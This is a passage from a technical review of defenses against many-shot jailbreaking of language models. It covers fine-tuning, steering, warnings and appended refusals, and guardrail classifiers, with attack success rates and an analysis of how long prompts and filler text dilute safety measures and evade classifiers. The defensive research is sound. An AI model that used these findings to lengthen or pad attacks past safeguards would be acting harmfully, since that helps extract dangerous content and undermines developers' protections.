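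While the earlier tests went to three times the trained length, Ackerman and Panickssery tested up to 48 shots, which is within the range they had trained on. A flat line within the trained range is weaker evidence than one that continues beyond it. They acknowledge that the slope might turn downward again at lengths they didn't test, but they find some reassurance in the earlier paper, where the slopes stayed constant into the hundreds of shots. However, those models had no special training against long attacks, so their curves provide little evidence of how far a learned resistance extends.

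Model size may also matter, because the steeper slopes of larger models may be harder to flatten than the slope of a model with 8 billion weights. But the reinforcement learning experiment also used one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the slope didn't change. Untuned Llama also learned readily from examples, insulting users almost every time after 48 shots.

The made-up labels look like the best of these explanations, but the evidence is indirect. A cleaner test would train four copies of one model, one for each combination of short or long attacks and fixed or changing labels, and test them on attacks much longer than those in the training data. This would take little compute at the scale Ackerman and Panickssery used.

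### How long an attack the fine-tuned model could resist

The projected failure at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, applies to the set where the slope stayed negative. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that jailbreaks start when the NLL per token falls to about 1.0, where its logarithm is zero. At 48 shots, the fine-tuned model's log NLL was 0.03 and falling by 0.011 with each doubling of the number of shots. At that rate, it would reach zero after 2.7 more doublings, at about 310 shots. With the margin of error on the slope, the estimate ranges from about 240 to 480 shots, so the published figure is reasonable given the threshold.

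The threshold is less certain. On the same questions, the untuned model with stripped labels had a log NLL of −0.06 at 48 shots, already past the supposed threshold, yet 99% of its replies were appropriate. If the fine-tuned model also stayed safe until −0.06, the attack would need about 14,000 shots, or 1.7 million tokens. The projection could be too pessimistic by a factor of more than 50, or too optimistic if the slope steepens outside the trained range.

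The projected failure point falls within the model's context window, contrary to what Ackerman and Panickssery believed. They give the window as 8,192 tokens, which was the limit of the previous model, Llama 3. Meta released Llama 3.1 with a window of 128,000 tokens. At 125 tokens per shot, the rate implied by their own projection, that window holds about 1,000 shots, roughly four times the projected failure point. A test with 256 or 1,000 shots would therefore fit, so researchers don't have to rely on the projection.

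Such a test is especially important because of experiments by Kim, Lee and colleagues. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, they used prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that prompt length was the main factor in whether an attack succeeded. Repeating the same shots, or filling the prompt with random dummy text, could also get past a model's safety training.

If very long prompts weaken safety training by themselves, the training in both fine-tuning experiments may not be enough. A model that has learned to refuse after many harmful examples may still answer a harmful request after 100,000 tokens of dummy text, because that text contains no such examples. A test at 6,000 or 8,000 tokens would not reveal the problem. Longer training prompts might fix it, and Ackerman and Panickssery suggest fine-tuning on longer attacks if resistance turns out to fade. The training set would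 probably also need long prompts with harmless or meaningless filler before a harmful request.

### Approaches that Ackerman and Panickssery abandoned

Ackerman and Panickssery rejected one variant even though it flattened the slopes remarkably well. In some of the attack examples, they also counted the fake assistant's answers toward the loss after a certain number of shots. The model then had to predict the fake assistant's harmful text and write a proper refusal as itself, which they hoped would sharpen its distinction between the two.

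The model's replies looked fine, and it did well on tests of ordinary abilities. But the method trains the model to write harmful answers as long as it attributes them to somebody else, and an attacker might find a prompt that brings them out in another setting. Ackerman and Panickssery considered the method too dangerous to pursue. Their caution seems right for a model with downloadable weights, since the developer can't correct copies that people already have. The slope is also a limited measure of safety, because a training method can produce an excellent slope on one attack while making the model more dangerous elsewhere.

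They also spent considerable effort trying to use activation steering to mark text by its true author. If every token from the user carried an internal signal meaning "the user wrote this", the model could recognize a fake assistant turn as user text despite its label.

The researchers tried adding three signals at various layers and strengths: one from their earlier work on how a model recognizes its own writing, the difference between activations at the real user and assistant labels, and the difference between activations on the text inside those turns. None stopped the attack without disrupting ordinary in-context learning.

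The model may have treated an unfamiliar signal as noise, so Ackerman and Panickssery added the signals during fine-tuning on the attack examples to let it adapt. They also tried signals that could change during training, and random signals kept apart from the directions the model uses most for ordinary news text. None of these signals reliably worked better than fine-tuning without one.

The model was also trained on exercises designed to teach it what the signals meant. In one, it saw random tokens, half with the user signal and half with the assistant signal, and had to repeat only the assistant's. It learned to do this perfectly and could do similar tasks, such as naming the assistant's first token, but it did poorly when it had to choose whether a passage came from the user or the assistant. The exercises didn't help at all with refusing many-shot attacks.

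So a model can detect who wrote a passage and still follow the example it sets. This is some evidence against the view that many-shot jailbreaking works mainly because the model misidentifies who wrote the text. It is also in slight tension with the explanation that made-up labels flattened the slope. The finding and this explanation are compatible if the labels worked by making the training examples more varied, rather than by teaching the model to identify speakers.

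### Training against the internal effect of the attack

Fine-tuning a model on sample attacks may not protect it against attacks the samples missed. Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this problem by attacking the model's activations instead of its prompt. During training, an algorithm searches for small changes to the activations that would make the model misbehave, and the model learns to behave well despite them.

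This could help against the drift that Chen and colleagues observed, in which harmful shots push a question's representation away from those of questions the model refuses. A model that had learned to refuse despite a push in that direction might resist many-shot prompts in formats its developer did not anticipate. But the push grows with the number of shots, so training against small changes could again only increase the number of shots an attack needs.

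A different kind of protection is to train the model to reason in writing about its safety rules before it replies, which puts some of its own well-behaved text between the last shot and the answer. Wolf and colleagues found that a model's own good replies lengthen the attack needed to overcome it, and careful reasoning might have a similar effect. However, a few hundred tokens of reasoning may have little effect against several hundred thousand tokens of harmful examples, and the examples could also influence the reasoning.

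For both methods, as for ordinary fine-tuning, the useful measurement is the slope over prompts much longer than those in training. It would also help to measure the drift in the question's representation. Chen and colleagues measured this drift in the same Llama model that Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned. Repeating the measurement on the fine-tuned version would show whether training stops the drift or only teaches the model to refuse despite it.

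## Adding warnings or refusals to the prompt

A developer can also add protective text to each prompt without changing the model. Anil and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0 and found that adding example refusals hardly weakened the attack, while adding a warning in ordinary language nearly stopped it. Later experiments suggest that the position of the added text explains much of this difference.

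### Where each defense puts its text

The In-Context Defense is older than many-shot jailbreaking. To make a model safer, the developer places a few harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, ahead of the user's message. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed the defense together with a short attack that makes a model less safe by using harmful answers in place of the refusals. Most research on in-context learning uses examples to make a model better at one task. Wei and colleagues instead used examples from many kinds of request, all with the same level of safety, to shift the model's behavior in general.

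The Cautionary Warning Defense uses instructions instead of examples. It adds a short paragraph before the user's text, warning the model that the next question may be an attempt to trick it into going against its values. Under these instructions, the model should reflect before answering and may refuse, but it should also consider that the question could be harmless. The defense then adds one sentence after the user's text: "Remember, only reply if it does not conflict with your principles." Neither addition mentions invented dialogues or long runs of examples, so a developer could use the same wording against other attempts to trick the model.

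SafeEnd, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2026, goes back to example refusals but uses only one and places it after the user's question.

| Defense | What the model reads, in order |
|---|---|
| In-Context Defense | refused requests, harmful shots, real question |
| Cautionary Warning Defense | warning, harmful shots, real question, short reminder |
| SafeEnd | harmful shots, real question, one refused request |

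### The test on Claude 2.0

Anil and colleagues picked 256 harmful questions and placed between 8 and 205 shots before them. For the In-Context Defense, they chose 20 other harmful questions, recorded Claude 2.0's refusals and checked by hand that each was a refusal. They put the same 20 question-and-refusal pairs in front of every attack. They counted the harmful answers using the classifier from their main experiments.

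With 205 shots, the attack succeeded 61% of the time against the unprotected model, 54% with the refusals and 2% with the warnings. The refusals also reduced the success rate slightly for shorter attacks, and the warnings kept it low at every length. Chance alone would produce a seven-point gap between two runs of 256 questions about one time in ten, but the small reductions at other lengths make it more likely that the refusals have a weak real effect.

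The paper isn't entirely clear about which questions these figures cover. In the main text, Anil and colleagues tie them to the deception category, but in the appendix they describe 256 questions from all the harm categories. The appendix's description fits the other data better. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, the undefended attack succeeded on 73% of deceptive requests at 205 shots, while the unweighted average over the four categories was 59%, much closer to 61%.

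The small sample limits how much a developer can trust the 2% figure. Two percent of 256 questions is about five harmful answers, which is compatible with a true rate between roughly 0.6% and 4.5%. Those five could also all belong to one category. If the questions were split evenly, each category had 64, so the attack success rate for that category would be about 8%.

### How far the 2% result reaches

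The experiment in the appendix added a warning to every prompt, with no classifier deciding which ones needed it. Maginative's *Anthropic Shares Research on Technique to Exploit Long Context Windows to Jailbreak* gives the experiment's result, the fall from 61% to 2%, as an example of a different defense, in which prompts are classified and modified.

A product that added the warning only to suspicious prompts would do worse, because the classifier would miss some attacks. If it caught 90% of attacks and the rest succeeded at the usual rate, the overall success rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 61%, or about 8%.

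The test also covered only one model, from 2023. A warning is an instruction, and newer models are better at following instructions, so the defense may work better now. But larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the shots, and if that trend has continued, a warning now has to counteract a stronger effect. Only a new test could show which change matters more.

Anil and colleagues always used the two warnings together, so it is unclear whether most of the effect comes from the long paragraph at the start or the single sentence at the end, or whether both are needed. They also left the effect on harmless prompts for later research.

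Anil and colleagues reported success rates for this experiment but no negative log-likelihoods, and therefore no slope. This is the biggest omission, because without the slope it's unclear whether the warnings prevent the attack or delay it. A rough calculation suggests how long any delay might be. Averaged over the four categories, undefended Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers 0.6% of the time at 8 shots and 10.6% at 32, so it probably passed 2% at around 14 shots. With the warnings, the rate was 2% at 205 shots.

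The published success rates are consistent with two explanations: the warnings only raised the intercept, or they also flattened the slope. If they only raised the intercept, they multiplied the number of shots needed by about 15. The attack would then return to a 61% success rate with about 3,000 shots, or a million tokens, which current models accept. If the warnings also flattened the slope, the attack might need far more shots than any context window holds.

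### Why 20 refusals have little effect among 205 harmful examples

Suppose a model weights every example in its prompt equally, as in the toy attention model that Anil and colleagues used to explain the power law. When an attacker adds n harmful shots, the 20 refusals together receive 20/(20 + n) of the weight.

| Harmful shots | Share of the 20 refusals |
|---|---|
| 8 | 71% |
| 32 | 38% |
| 128 | 14% |
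| 205 | 9% |
| 2,900 | 0.7% |

The last row is roughly what fits into a million-token window. To keep half the weight, the defender would have to match the attacker's shots one for one. Anil and colleagues considered adding more refusals as the attack grows, but judged it impractical to adjust a defense to the scale of each attack.

The measured effect is about as small as the shares suggest. On the undefended averages, an attacker would lose seven points by cutting the attack from 205 shots to about 160. The 20 refusals therefore offset very roughly 45 harmful examples, and an attacker with a long context window can add another 45. This agrees with the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, which implies that a fixed set of refusals at the start delays the attack by a roughly fixed amount.

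Equal weighting is only an illustration. Real attention heads weight some tokens more than others, and a model's chance of refusing doesn't necessarily match the share of refusals in its prompt. If equal weighting were accurate, the position of the refusals in the prompt wouldn't matter.

### The same refusal in three positions

Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They inserted one fixed pair, a request for help bypassing system security checks and a one-line refusal, at the start of the prompt, in the middle of the harmful shots, or after the real question. The pair comes from earlier work on repairing the safety of fine-tuned models with a single example. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers to requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, another public collection of harmful requests.

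| Position of the refused request | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| End | 4.2% | 4.5% |

The position of the refusals mattered far more than their number. In the same study, an In-Context Defense with ten refusals lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench to 55.0%, only three points better than a single refusal at the start of the prompt. Moving that single refusal to the end lowered the rate by almost 54 points. A single refusal at the end also did better than two training-based defenses, which left success rates of 28.0% and 25.0%. Those defenses were designed for attacks spread over several turns of conversation, so the comparison is weak evidence about fine-tuning aimed at many-shot prompts, which Ackerman and Panickssery found very effective on the same model.

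The middle position is useful for the experiment but awkward in practice, because a developer would first have to find the invented exchanges inside the user's text. A developer can always add text at the end, because they edit the prompt after the attacker has written it.

These results may also explain the gap on Claude 2.0. The Cautionary Warning Defense put some of its text after the question, while the In-Context Defense put all of its text before the attack. If position matters as much for Claude as for Llama, the short reminder at the end may have produced most of the Cautionary Warning Defense's effect. Chen and colleagues did not include that defense in their comparison, so there is no direct evidence on whether a reminder or a refusal works better in that position.

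The test may have favored SafeEnd. To keep the data consistent, Chen and colleagues made sure that all the harmful questions in the shots opened with the same three words, and the request in the appended pair opens with them too. The pair therefore looks like the latest shot in the attacker's series, except that it ends in a refusal. It might be less effective after shots written in another style or language.

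### Longer attacks and stronger models

Chen and colleagues found that a single refusal did not become a weaker defense when they lengthened the attack. It would be expected to weaken if every example in the prompt had equal influence, because the refusal's share would fall from 3% at 32 shots to 0.4% at 256.

| Model | Highest rate given without a defense | Rate with SafeEnd, 32 to 256 shots |
|---|---|---|
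| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | at most about 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | at most about 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% | at most about 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1% | at most about 2.5% |

The SafeEnd results cover several models, so they are better evidence than the Claude 2.0 experiment that the defense does more than delay the attack. But they share a weakness with that experiment, because the negative log-likelihood can keep falling while success rates stay near zero. This is hard to check on OpenAI's and Google's hosted models, but researchers could measure the slope with SafeEnd in place on Llama and Qwen, whose weights can be downloaded.

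The attacks were also probably much shorter than those on Claude 2.0. Chen and colleagues report an average prompt of 2,649 tokens for GPT-4o, including the refusal. If that is a 32-shot prompt, each shot takes about 80 tokens, and 256 shots would take roughly 21,000. The longest attacks on Claude 2.0 used nearly 70,000. Length may not matter much, because an appended refusal stays next to the answer however long the prompt is, but the experiment didn't test long enough prompts to show that.

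The undefended rates are less certain than the defended ones because the shot counts in the paper conflict. Chen and colleagues' discussion of longer attacks implies lower rates at 32 shots than their main table gives, such as 22.0% instead of 39.5% for Qwen.

If the discussion is right and the other results in the table come from 32 shots, some of the weaker defenses were even less effective than they appear. The In-Context Defense, with which attacks succeeded 34.0% of the time on Qwen, would have been worse than no defense. A refusal at the start of the prompt might not have helped Llama either. SafeEnd's attack success rates stayed low at every length, so the case for it holds whichever shot count is correct.

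The undefended attack succeeded only about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which left less room for any defense to improve. SafeEnd lowered their HarmBench attack success rates to 4.5% and 4.2%, while the In-Context Defense left them at 9.7% and 9.8%. SafeEnd eliminated a little over half of the successful attacks on these commercial models, compared with more than 90% on Llama and Qwen.

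All four models ended up between 3.5% and 4.5% on both collections of requests, although they started as far apart as 10% and 75%. This suggests the remaining cases may have little to do with the shots. They could be requests the models would answer even without the shots, or harmless answers that Llama Guard 3 labeled unsafe. If so, SafeEnd removed nearly all of the attack's effect on GPT-4o and Gemini as well. Checking this would require reading the remaining answers.

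### Harmful examples as temporary fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues appended one refusal to the prompt because they theorized that harmful examples act like temporary fine-tuning. If so, a refusal should act like a small amount of safety training in the opposite direction.

The argument starts from an identity in linear algebra. Let A be the input that a layer with weights W receives for some token, and let ΔA be the change in that input caused by earlier text. Then

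W·(A + ΔA) = (W + W·ΔA·Aᵀ/‖A‖²)·A

Adding context to the input while the weights stay fixed gives the same output as keeping the original input and changing the weights, so one can describe the effect of context as a temporary change to the weights. This is true of any text, including a recipe or a train timetable. To call the change fine-tuning on harmful data, one must also show that it moves the weights in the direction that training on such data would.

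Chen and colleagues mostly assume this step. They define the representation of a question x after N harmful examples as the one that the model would have after a small training step on those examples. For small steps, the shift in the representation is then approximately

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N)·Σ ∇Z(x)·∇L_i

where Z(x) is the representation of the question, L_i is the model's loss on the i-th harmful answer, η is the size of the step, and the symbol ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the weights. Each harmful example pushes the representation in the direction that training on that example would.

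The formula doesn't explain why the attack gets stronger with more shots. Dividing by N turns the sum into an average, and the average over 16 similar examples is about the same as the average over 2. Matching the steady drift that Chen and colleagues observed between 1 and 16 shots requires the extra assumption that η grows with the number of examples.

To describe the defense, they add a second shift:

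ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

The appended refusal can't move the question back toward the region that the model refuses, as it is supposed to do after the harmful shots move the question away. In Llama, as in other models of its type, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a refusal that comes after the question can't change the activations at the question. With the refusal at the end, ΔZ_safe(x) is therefore exactly zero.

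A refusal can shift the question's representation only if it comes before the question, at the start or in the middle of the prompt. The defense worked badly in those positions, so the theory, taken literally, predicts the opposite of the observed effect of position.

A weaker version of the theory could avoid the objection about reading order if its formula described the start of the answer instead of the question. The model begins its answer after reading everything, including the appended pair, so the refusal can change its activations at that point. This version would still need an explanation for why order matters so much, because a sum of small shifts is the same in any order.

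It would also need to explain how one refusal can outweigh 32 or 256 harmful examples. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has concentrated refusals in a small region of the model's internal space, so a single refusal produces an unusually large and focused correction. One reason to doubt this is that training changes a model least on text it already predicts well, and a safety-trained model should predict refusals well. A refusal is harder to predict after dozens of harmful answers, so a late refusal could have more effect than an early one. This might explain the position effect, but supporting it would require measuring the correction at each position.

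A simpler explanation is that models give a lot of weight to the most recent text. With SafeEnd, the last answer in the prompt is a refusal, and the model continues the pattern. SafeEnd also works against multi-turn attacks, which don't rely on a block of invented examples. That fits this explanation more easily than the idea that SafeEnd cancels harmful training.

More simply, the model may sometimes respond to the appended request instead of the user's. Llama Guard 3 would mark such a reply as safe, and the attack would count as a failure. This can't happen very often on ordinary prompts, because the models' scores on harmless tasks barely changed. It could still happen after a long run of harmful shots.

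Two tests would help to separate these explanations. The first would append a harmless question with a normal answer, which interrupts the harmful series without showing a refusal. If that worked nearly as well, the content of the refusal would matter less than the interruption. The second would compare the activations at the start of the answer with and without SafeEnd's appended pair. Chen and colleagues plotted the drift for attacks without the pair, so the same method would show whether SafeEnd reverses it. The defense's measured success doesn't depend on the theory being right.

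### Protection at the start of a long prompt

Developers usually put safety instructions in the system prompt, at the beginning. If the effect of these instructions depends on how close they are to the answer, they should weaken as the prompt grows, even if the text in between is harmless. Lowet and Kurzeja tested this in *Constitutional adapters* by placing up to 65,536 tokens of *The Horse in History*, a 1908 book, between a system prompt and a jailbreak. The jailbreak used two fixed templates from a public collection, without many-shot examples.

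The main model tested was Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with downloadable weights. Without any filler, the jailbreak succeeded about 56% of the time. A short system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests lowered this to about 35%, and a 7,700-token summary of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have, lowered it to about 13%. System prompts can therefore give substantial protection when the attack immediately follows them.

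That protection weakened as the filler grew, until the model resisted fewer attacks than it did with no system prompt and the same amount of filler. Filler also affected the undefended model, which resisted 45% of attacks without filler, 53% with 8,192 tokens and 36% with 65,536.

Lowet and Kurzeja designed the test around earlier findings that models attend less to the system prompt as a conversation gets longer. This dilution can explain why the benefit disappears, but it should only return the attack success rate to the undefended level. The reason for the extra harm is unknown. One guess is that the short prompt's closing instruction, to help fully and without hedging when a request is legitimate, kept its effect longer than the instruction to refuse did. Testing each instruction separately could check this.

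Small trained adapters held up much better. An adapter is a set of extra weights that a developer adds to a finished model. Lowet and Kurzeja trained one on stories and advice in which an AI follows the principles in Claude's constitution, and another on similar texts about careful everyday work. They subtracted the second from the first to remove whatever the model had learned from the style of the texts alone. The resulting adapter has about 426,000 weights, compared with more than 4 billion in the model. Without filler, it brought the jailbreak's success rate below 2% in all three training runs, and it stayed effective as the filler grew.

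The adapter acts on every token, including those at the end of the prompt, so its effect doesn't weaken with distance from the start. It counts as a training-based method, although it leaves the original weights unchanged and a developer can switch it off.

The experiment provides limited evidence about many-shot jailbreaking for two reasons. Three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5-4B use linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size summary instead of looking back at each token. The system prompt may therefore lose its effect sooner than in a model with ordinary attention throughout. The filler was also harmless, so the experiment shows only that the adapters can still work when the system prompt is far back in the context.

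*PANDAS* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2025) found that a safety reminder in the system prompt helped when a prompt contained few harmful examples but lost its effect as the number of examples grew.

This evidence suggests that the opening warning in the Cautionary Warning Defense is weaker than the closing one. In the longest attacks on Claude 2.0, the opening warning came nearly 70,000 tokens before the question, slightly more than the length of the longest filler in the Qwen experiment. It may still help in a way the closing warning can't, because models read from left to right and only an opening warning can influence how they process the harmful examples. Testing each warning alone, on attacks of several lengths, would show whether this influence makes the defense more effective.

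Until someone runs that test, a developer who adds only one piece of text has good reason to put it at the end of the prompt. In a long conversation, that means adding it again after each new message, because thousands of tokens soon follow the earlier copy.

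## Classifying or rewriting long prompts before the model reads them

A developer can check each prompt first and act only on the suspicious ones, instead of adding text to every prompt. Anil and colleagues compared this approach with how Anthropic identified questions about elections and added context to them.

Such a defense needs a detector and a response. Once the detector flags a prompt, the developer can block it, add a warning, rewrite it, or send it to a slower and more accurate check. The right response depends largely on how often the detector is wrong. A detector too unreliable for blocking can still be good enough for deciding which prompts get a warning.

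### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 long prompt in 10,000 is a many-shot attack, and that a classifier catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless prompts. A million long prompts would then include 100 attacks. The classifier would flag 90 of them, along with 9,999 harmless prompts, so fewer than 1% of flagged prompts would be attacks.

If the developer blocks every flagged prompt, 9,999 harmless requests go unanswered and all 90 flagged attacks fail. If the developer adds a warning instead, the harmless requests still get answers, but about 2 of the 90 attacks would succeed, assuming the warning worked as well as it did on Claude 2.0. Neither approach would stop the 10 attacks that the classifier missed. Blocking would wrongly refuse more than 5,000 harmless requests for each additional attack it stopped. A developer might accept that many wrongful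 refusals to protect instructions for a nerve agent, but would be unlikely to accept them to prevent insults.

Catching every attack would only lower the ratio of false alarms to detected attacks from 111 to 100, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to 11. If a second, equally accurate classifier checked the flagged prompts and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, 81 attacks and 100 harmless prompts would remain flagged, or little more than one false alarm per attack. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real classifiers share some mistakes; if one wrongly flags a toxicology textbook, another often will too.

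### Filters for strange text

A perplexity filter rejects text whose perplexity is too high. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, and equals e raised to the average negative log-likelihood per token. The filter can catch jailbreaks that rely on strings of gibberish found by automated search, and it needs no information about which content is harmful.

Many-shot prompts consist of fluent questions and answers, so a perplexity filter has little to detect. In tests by Chen and colleagues, such a filter stopped only about a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On HarmBench, it lowered the attack success rate from 63.5% to 56.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 39.5% to 35.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On AdvBench, the rates fell from 74.8% to 67.0% and from 43.5% to 39.0%, respectively.

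Longer attacks may be even harder to catch with a perplexity filter. Each shot makes the next harmful answer more predictable, so the average perplexity of the prompt should fall as the attack grows. A developer could look for unusually regular text instead, but that would also flag translation examples, server logs and tables.

### Paraphrasing and summarizing

A second model could also reword the prompt. Paraphrasing disrupts attacks that depend on exact wording, but a faithful paraphrase would preserve the pattern that many-shot jailbreaking relies on. It might still help by making the invented turns look less like real ones, as stripping the role labels does.

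The main danger of paraphrasing a legitimate document is changing its meaning. Suppose the paraphrasing model gets one sentence in 1,000 wrong. A 500-page contract might have 10,000 sentences, so the main model would receive about ten errors, and the user wouldn't know where they were. Paraphrasing would also ruin tasks that depend on the exact text, such as proofreading, checking quotations and debugging code.

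Summarizing the prompt would probably stop the attack more reliably, since it could reduce 200 invented exchanges to one sentence describing them, leaving the model no pattern to continue. But it would also give up much of the benefit of a long context window. A legitimate prompt that teaches the model a task would lose its examples, and the model might be unable to answer a question about one clause of a long contract.

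Long inputs are also too common to treat as exceptions. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and found that inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and replies about 600. Paraphrasing every input would generate about 32 times as much text as the replies. If rewriting has a place, it is for flagged inputs, and the rewriting model would need its own protection because it has to read the whole attack.

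### How length affects guardrail classifiers

A classifier that works on short messages may fail on long ones. *LongGuard*, published in August 2026 by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tested 15 guardrail classifiers (13 models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting) on inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. Each input was a passage that existing benchmarks label safe or unsafe, surrounded by harmless text from Wikipedia.

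On average, recall of the unsafe passages fell by about 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B held up best, falling from 84% to 69%, while WildGuard-7B fell from 86% to 0.1%. Recall of safe passages fell by only 1.3 points on average, so longer inputs mainly caused classifiers to miss unsafe text.

To find out whether length itself was to blame, the researchers also filled inputs with copies of the unsafe passage.

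| Content of the input | Recall at about 250 words | Recall at about 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| One unsafe passage in harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% |
| The unsafe passage repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% |

Most of the drop therefore came from dilution. The researchers measured attention inside six of the classifiers and found that the share going to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five as the harmless text grew. In inputs of 8,000 words or more, hiding the harmless text from the classifiers raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. Giving them an equally short piece of the harmless text instead lowered recall to 24.0%, so shortening the input helps only if the unsafe part remains.

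A many-shot prompt looks more like the repeated passage, because nearly all of it is harmful. But its shots differ from one another and can disrupt the classifier itself, so the catch rate for the repeated passage, about two thirds at 32,000 words for a typical classifier, may not apply to many-shot attacks.

*LongGuard* includes a direct test with 320 many-shot prompts that averaged about 26,000 words. The six classifiers caught 73.6% of them on average. PolyGuard-7B and the strict version of Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught practically all, three others caught between 75% and 81%, and YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which mostly failed to give valid verdicts, caught only 10.6%. Mean recall fell from 93.3% on the shortest prompts to 39.4% on the longest, which ran to 58,000 words. The repeated-passage test is the better model of a many-shot prompt, but it overstated how well the classifiers detect very long attacks.

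### Checking a prompt in chunks

The researchers' most effective remedy was to cut an input into segments of 64 to 512 words, depending on the input's length, classify each one separately, and label the whole input unsafe if any segment was unsafe. This turns a many-shot prompt into a series of short harmful passages, which are much closer to guardrails' training data.

With this method, all six classifiers, including YuFeng-XGuard-8B, caught all 320 many-shot prompts. The average score across the paper's five benchmarks rose by 22 points. An alternative that takes less computation, sharpening the attention of selected parts of the classifier, raised mean recall on many-shot prompts only from 73.6% to 79.8%.

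The many-shot test contained no harmless prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. On the main benchmark, checking prompts in segments raised the false-alarm rate from 17% to 29%. Each segment gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and the mistakes are independent, a harmless document with 64 segments has a 47% chance of being flagged.

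In the base-rate example, a 29% false-alarm rate would mean about 2,900 false alarms for each attack caught, even if the method detected every attack. Ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer, because the benchmark includes harmless requests that people wrote to look harmful. Still, a developer could hardly block every prompt the method flags.

For many-shot attacks, it would make more sense to count the unsafe segments. With 64 segments and the same independent 1% error rate, fewer than 1 in 200,000 harmless documents would get seven or more false flags, while a good classifier should flag most segments of a many-shot prompt. The improvement would be smaller in practice because false flags would cluster in documents such as crime novels, which can look dangerous on many pages. Counting would also miss a single harmful request buried in a long document, which needs the more sensitive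 check.

### Passing the result of the check to the model

In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that refuses a prompt if a check finds it clearly unsafe. Otherwise, the system places a short safety report before the prompt and sends both to the main model.

In the simpler version, a small guard model labels the prompt safe, unsafe or controversial and lists any risk categories in a report of about 28 tokens. The more thorough version uses an agent, a language model that can run several tools. It can extract names and relationships from the prompt, search for known jailbreak phrases and run other classifiers. It then recommends blocking, flagging or allowing the prompt and writes a report of roughly 190 to 300 tokens, depending on the model behind the agent.

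The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench requests for the final answers of Qwen3-Thinking, one of the four models that Xu and colleagues protected.

| Attack | No defense | Guard model | Agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 | Agent using GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that lend false authority | 82% | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| Disguised request that the model reconstructs | 98% | 67% | 1% | 15% |
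| Misleading story in one message | 75% | 46% | 7% | 26% |
| Misleading story over several messages | 100% | 69% | 54% | 50% |
| Manipulation of the model's reasoning | 88% | 70% | 54% | 27% |

The agent usually did better than the guard model, but neither choice of agent was best against every attack. Xu and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so the success rates overstate the harm from the attacks that still got through. Against the guard model, attacks on the model's reasoning still succeeded 70% of the time, but the average harmfulness of the replies fell from 2.77 to 1.30 on a scale where 1 is a refusal or safe redirection.

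None of the five attacks was many-shot jailbreaking. The success rates also combine the effects of blocking and the report, so we can't tell from them how much a report helps when the prompt gets through. Xu and colleagues measured attack success, harmfulness and report length, but not false alarms on harmless prompts, which are especially important because of the base-rate problem.

In one of their examples, a request for identity-theft methods was framed as an educational project. The guard model labeled it safe, and the main model, given a report saying so, praised the project as ethically sound. When the agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the same request as suspicious, the main model responded cautiously. A report that wrongly labels a prompt safe might be worse than no report, because it could make the main model less careful. Adding text only when the check finds a risk would avoid this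 problem.

Xu and colleagues also put the report before the user's text. Against a many-shot attack, the report should probably go after the final question, like the refusal in SafeEnd.

### Checking the answer as well

Sharma and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty with long prompts by having one classifier read only the model's answer. This classifier never receives the shots, so they can't dilute the harmful text or disrupt the classification. It scores the answer after every token and stops the reply if the score passes a threshold. A separate classifier checks the prompt, partly to catch instructions that would make the answer unreadable to the first classifier, such as a request to reply in code.

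Both are Constitutional Classifiers, named for the written list of permitted and forbidden topics that guides their training. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, but purifying restricted chemicals is not. Sharma and colleagues had a helpful-only model write prompts and answers on both kinds of topic, then varied them through translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, including long ones. It wrote a template, which further calls to the model filled in.

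To test a prototype, they offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. The prototype was too strict for real use because it would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of the jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone.

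Sharma and colleagues write that the output classifier mitigates many-shot jailbreaking and note that none of the successful reports used the technique. The absence of such reports is weaker evidence than a measured success rate, because the participants knew how the system worked and so may have seen little point in trying an attack that ends in an openly harmful answer. The automated test drew on published jailbreaks, including the work by Anil and colleagues, but Sharma and colleagues don't give a separate figure for many-shot prompts in their main results.

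### Closer review of a few prompts

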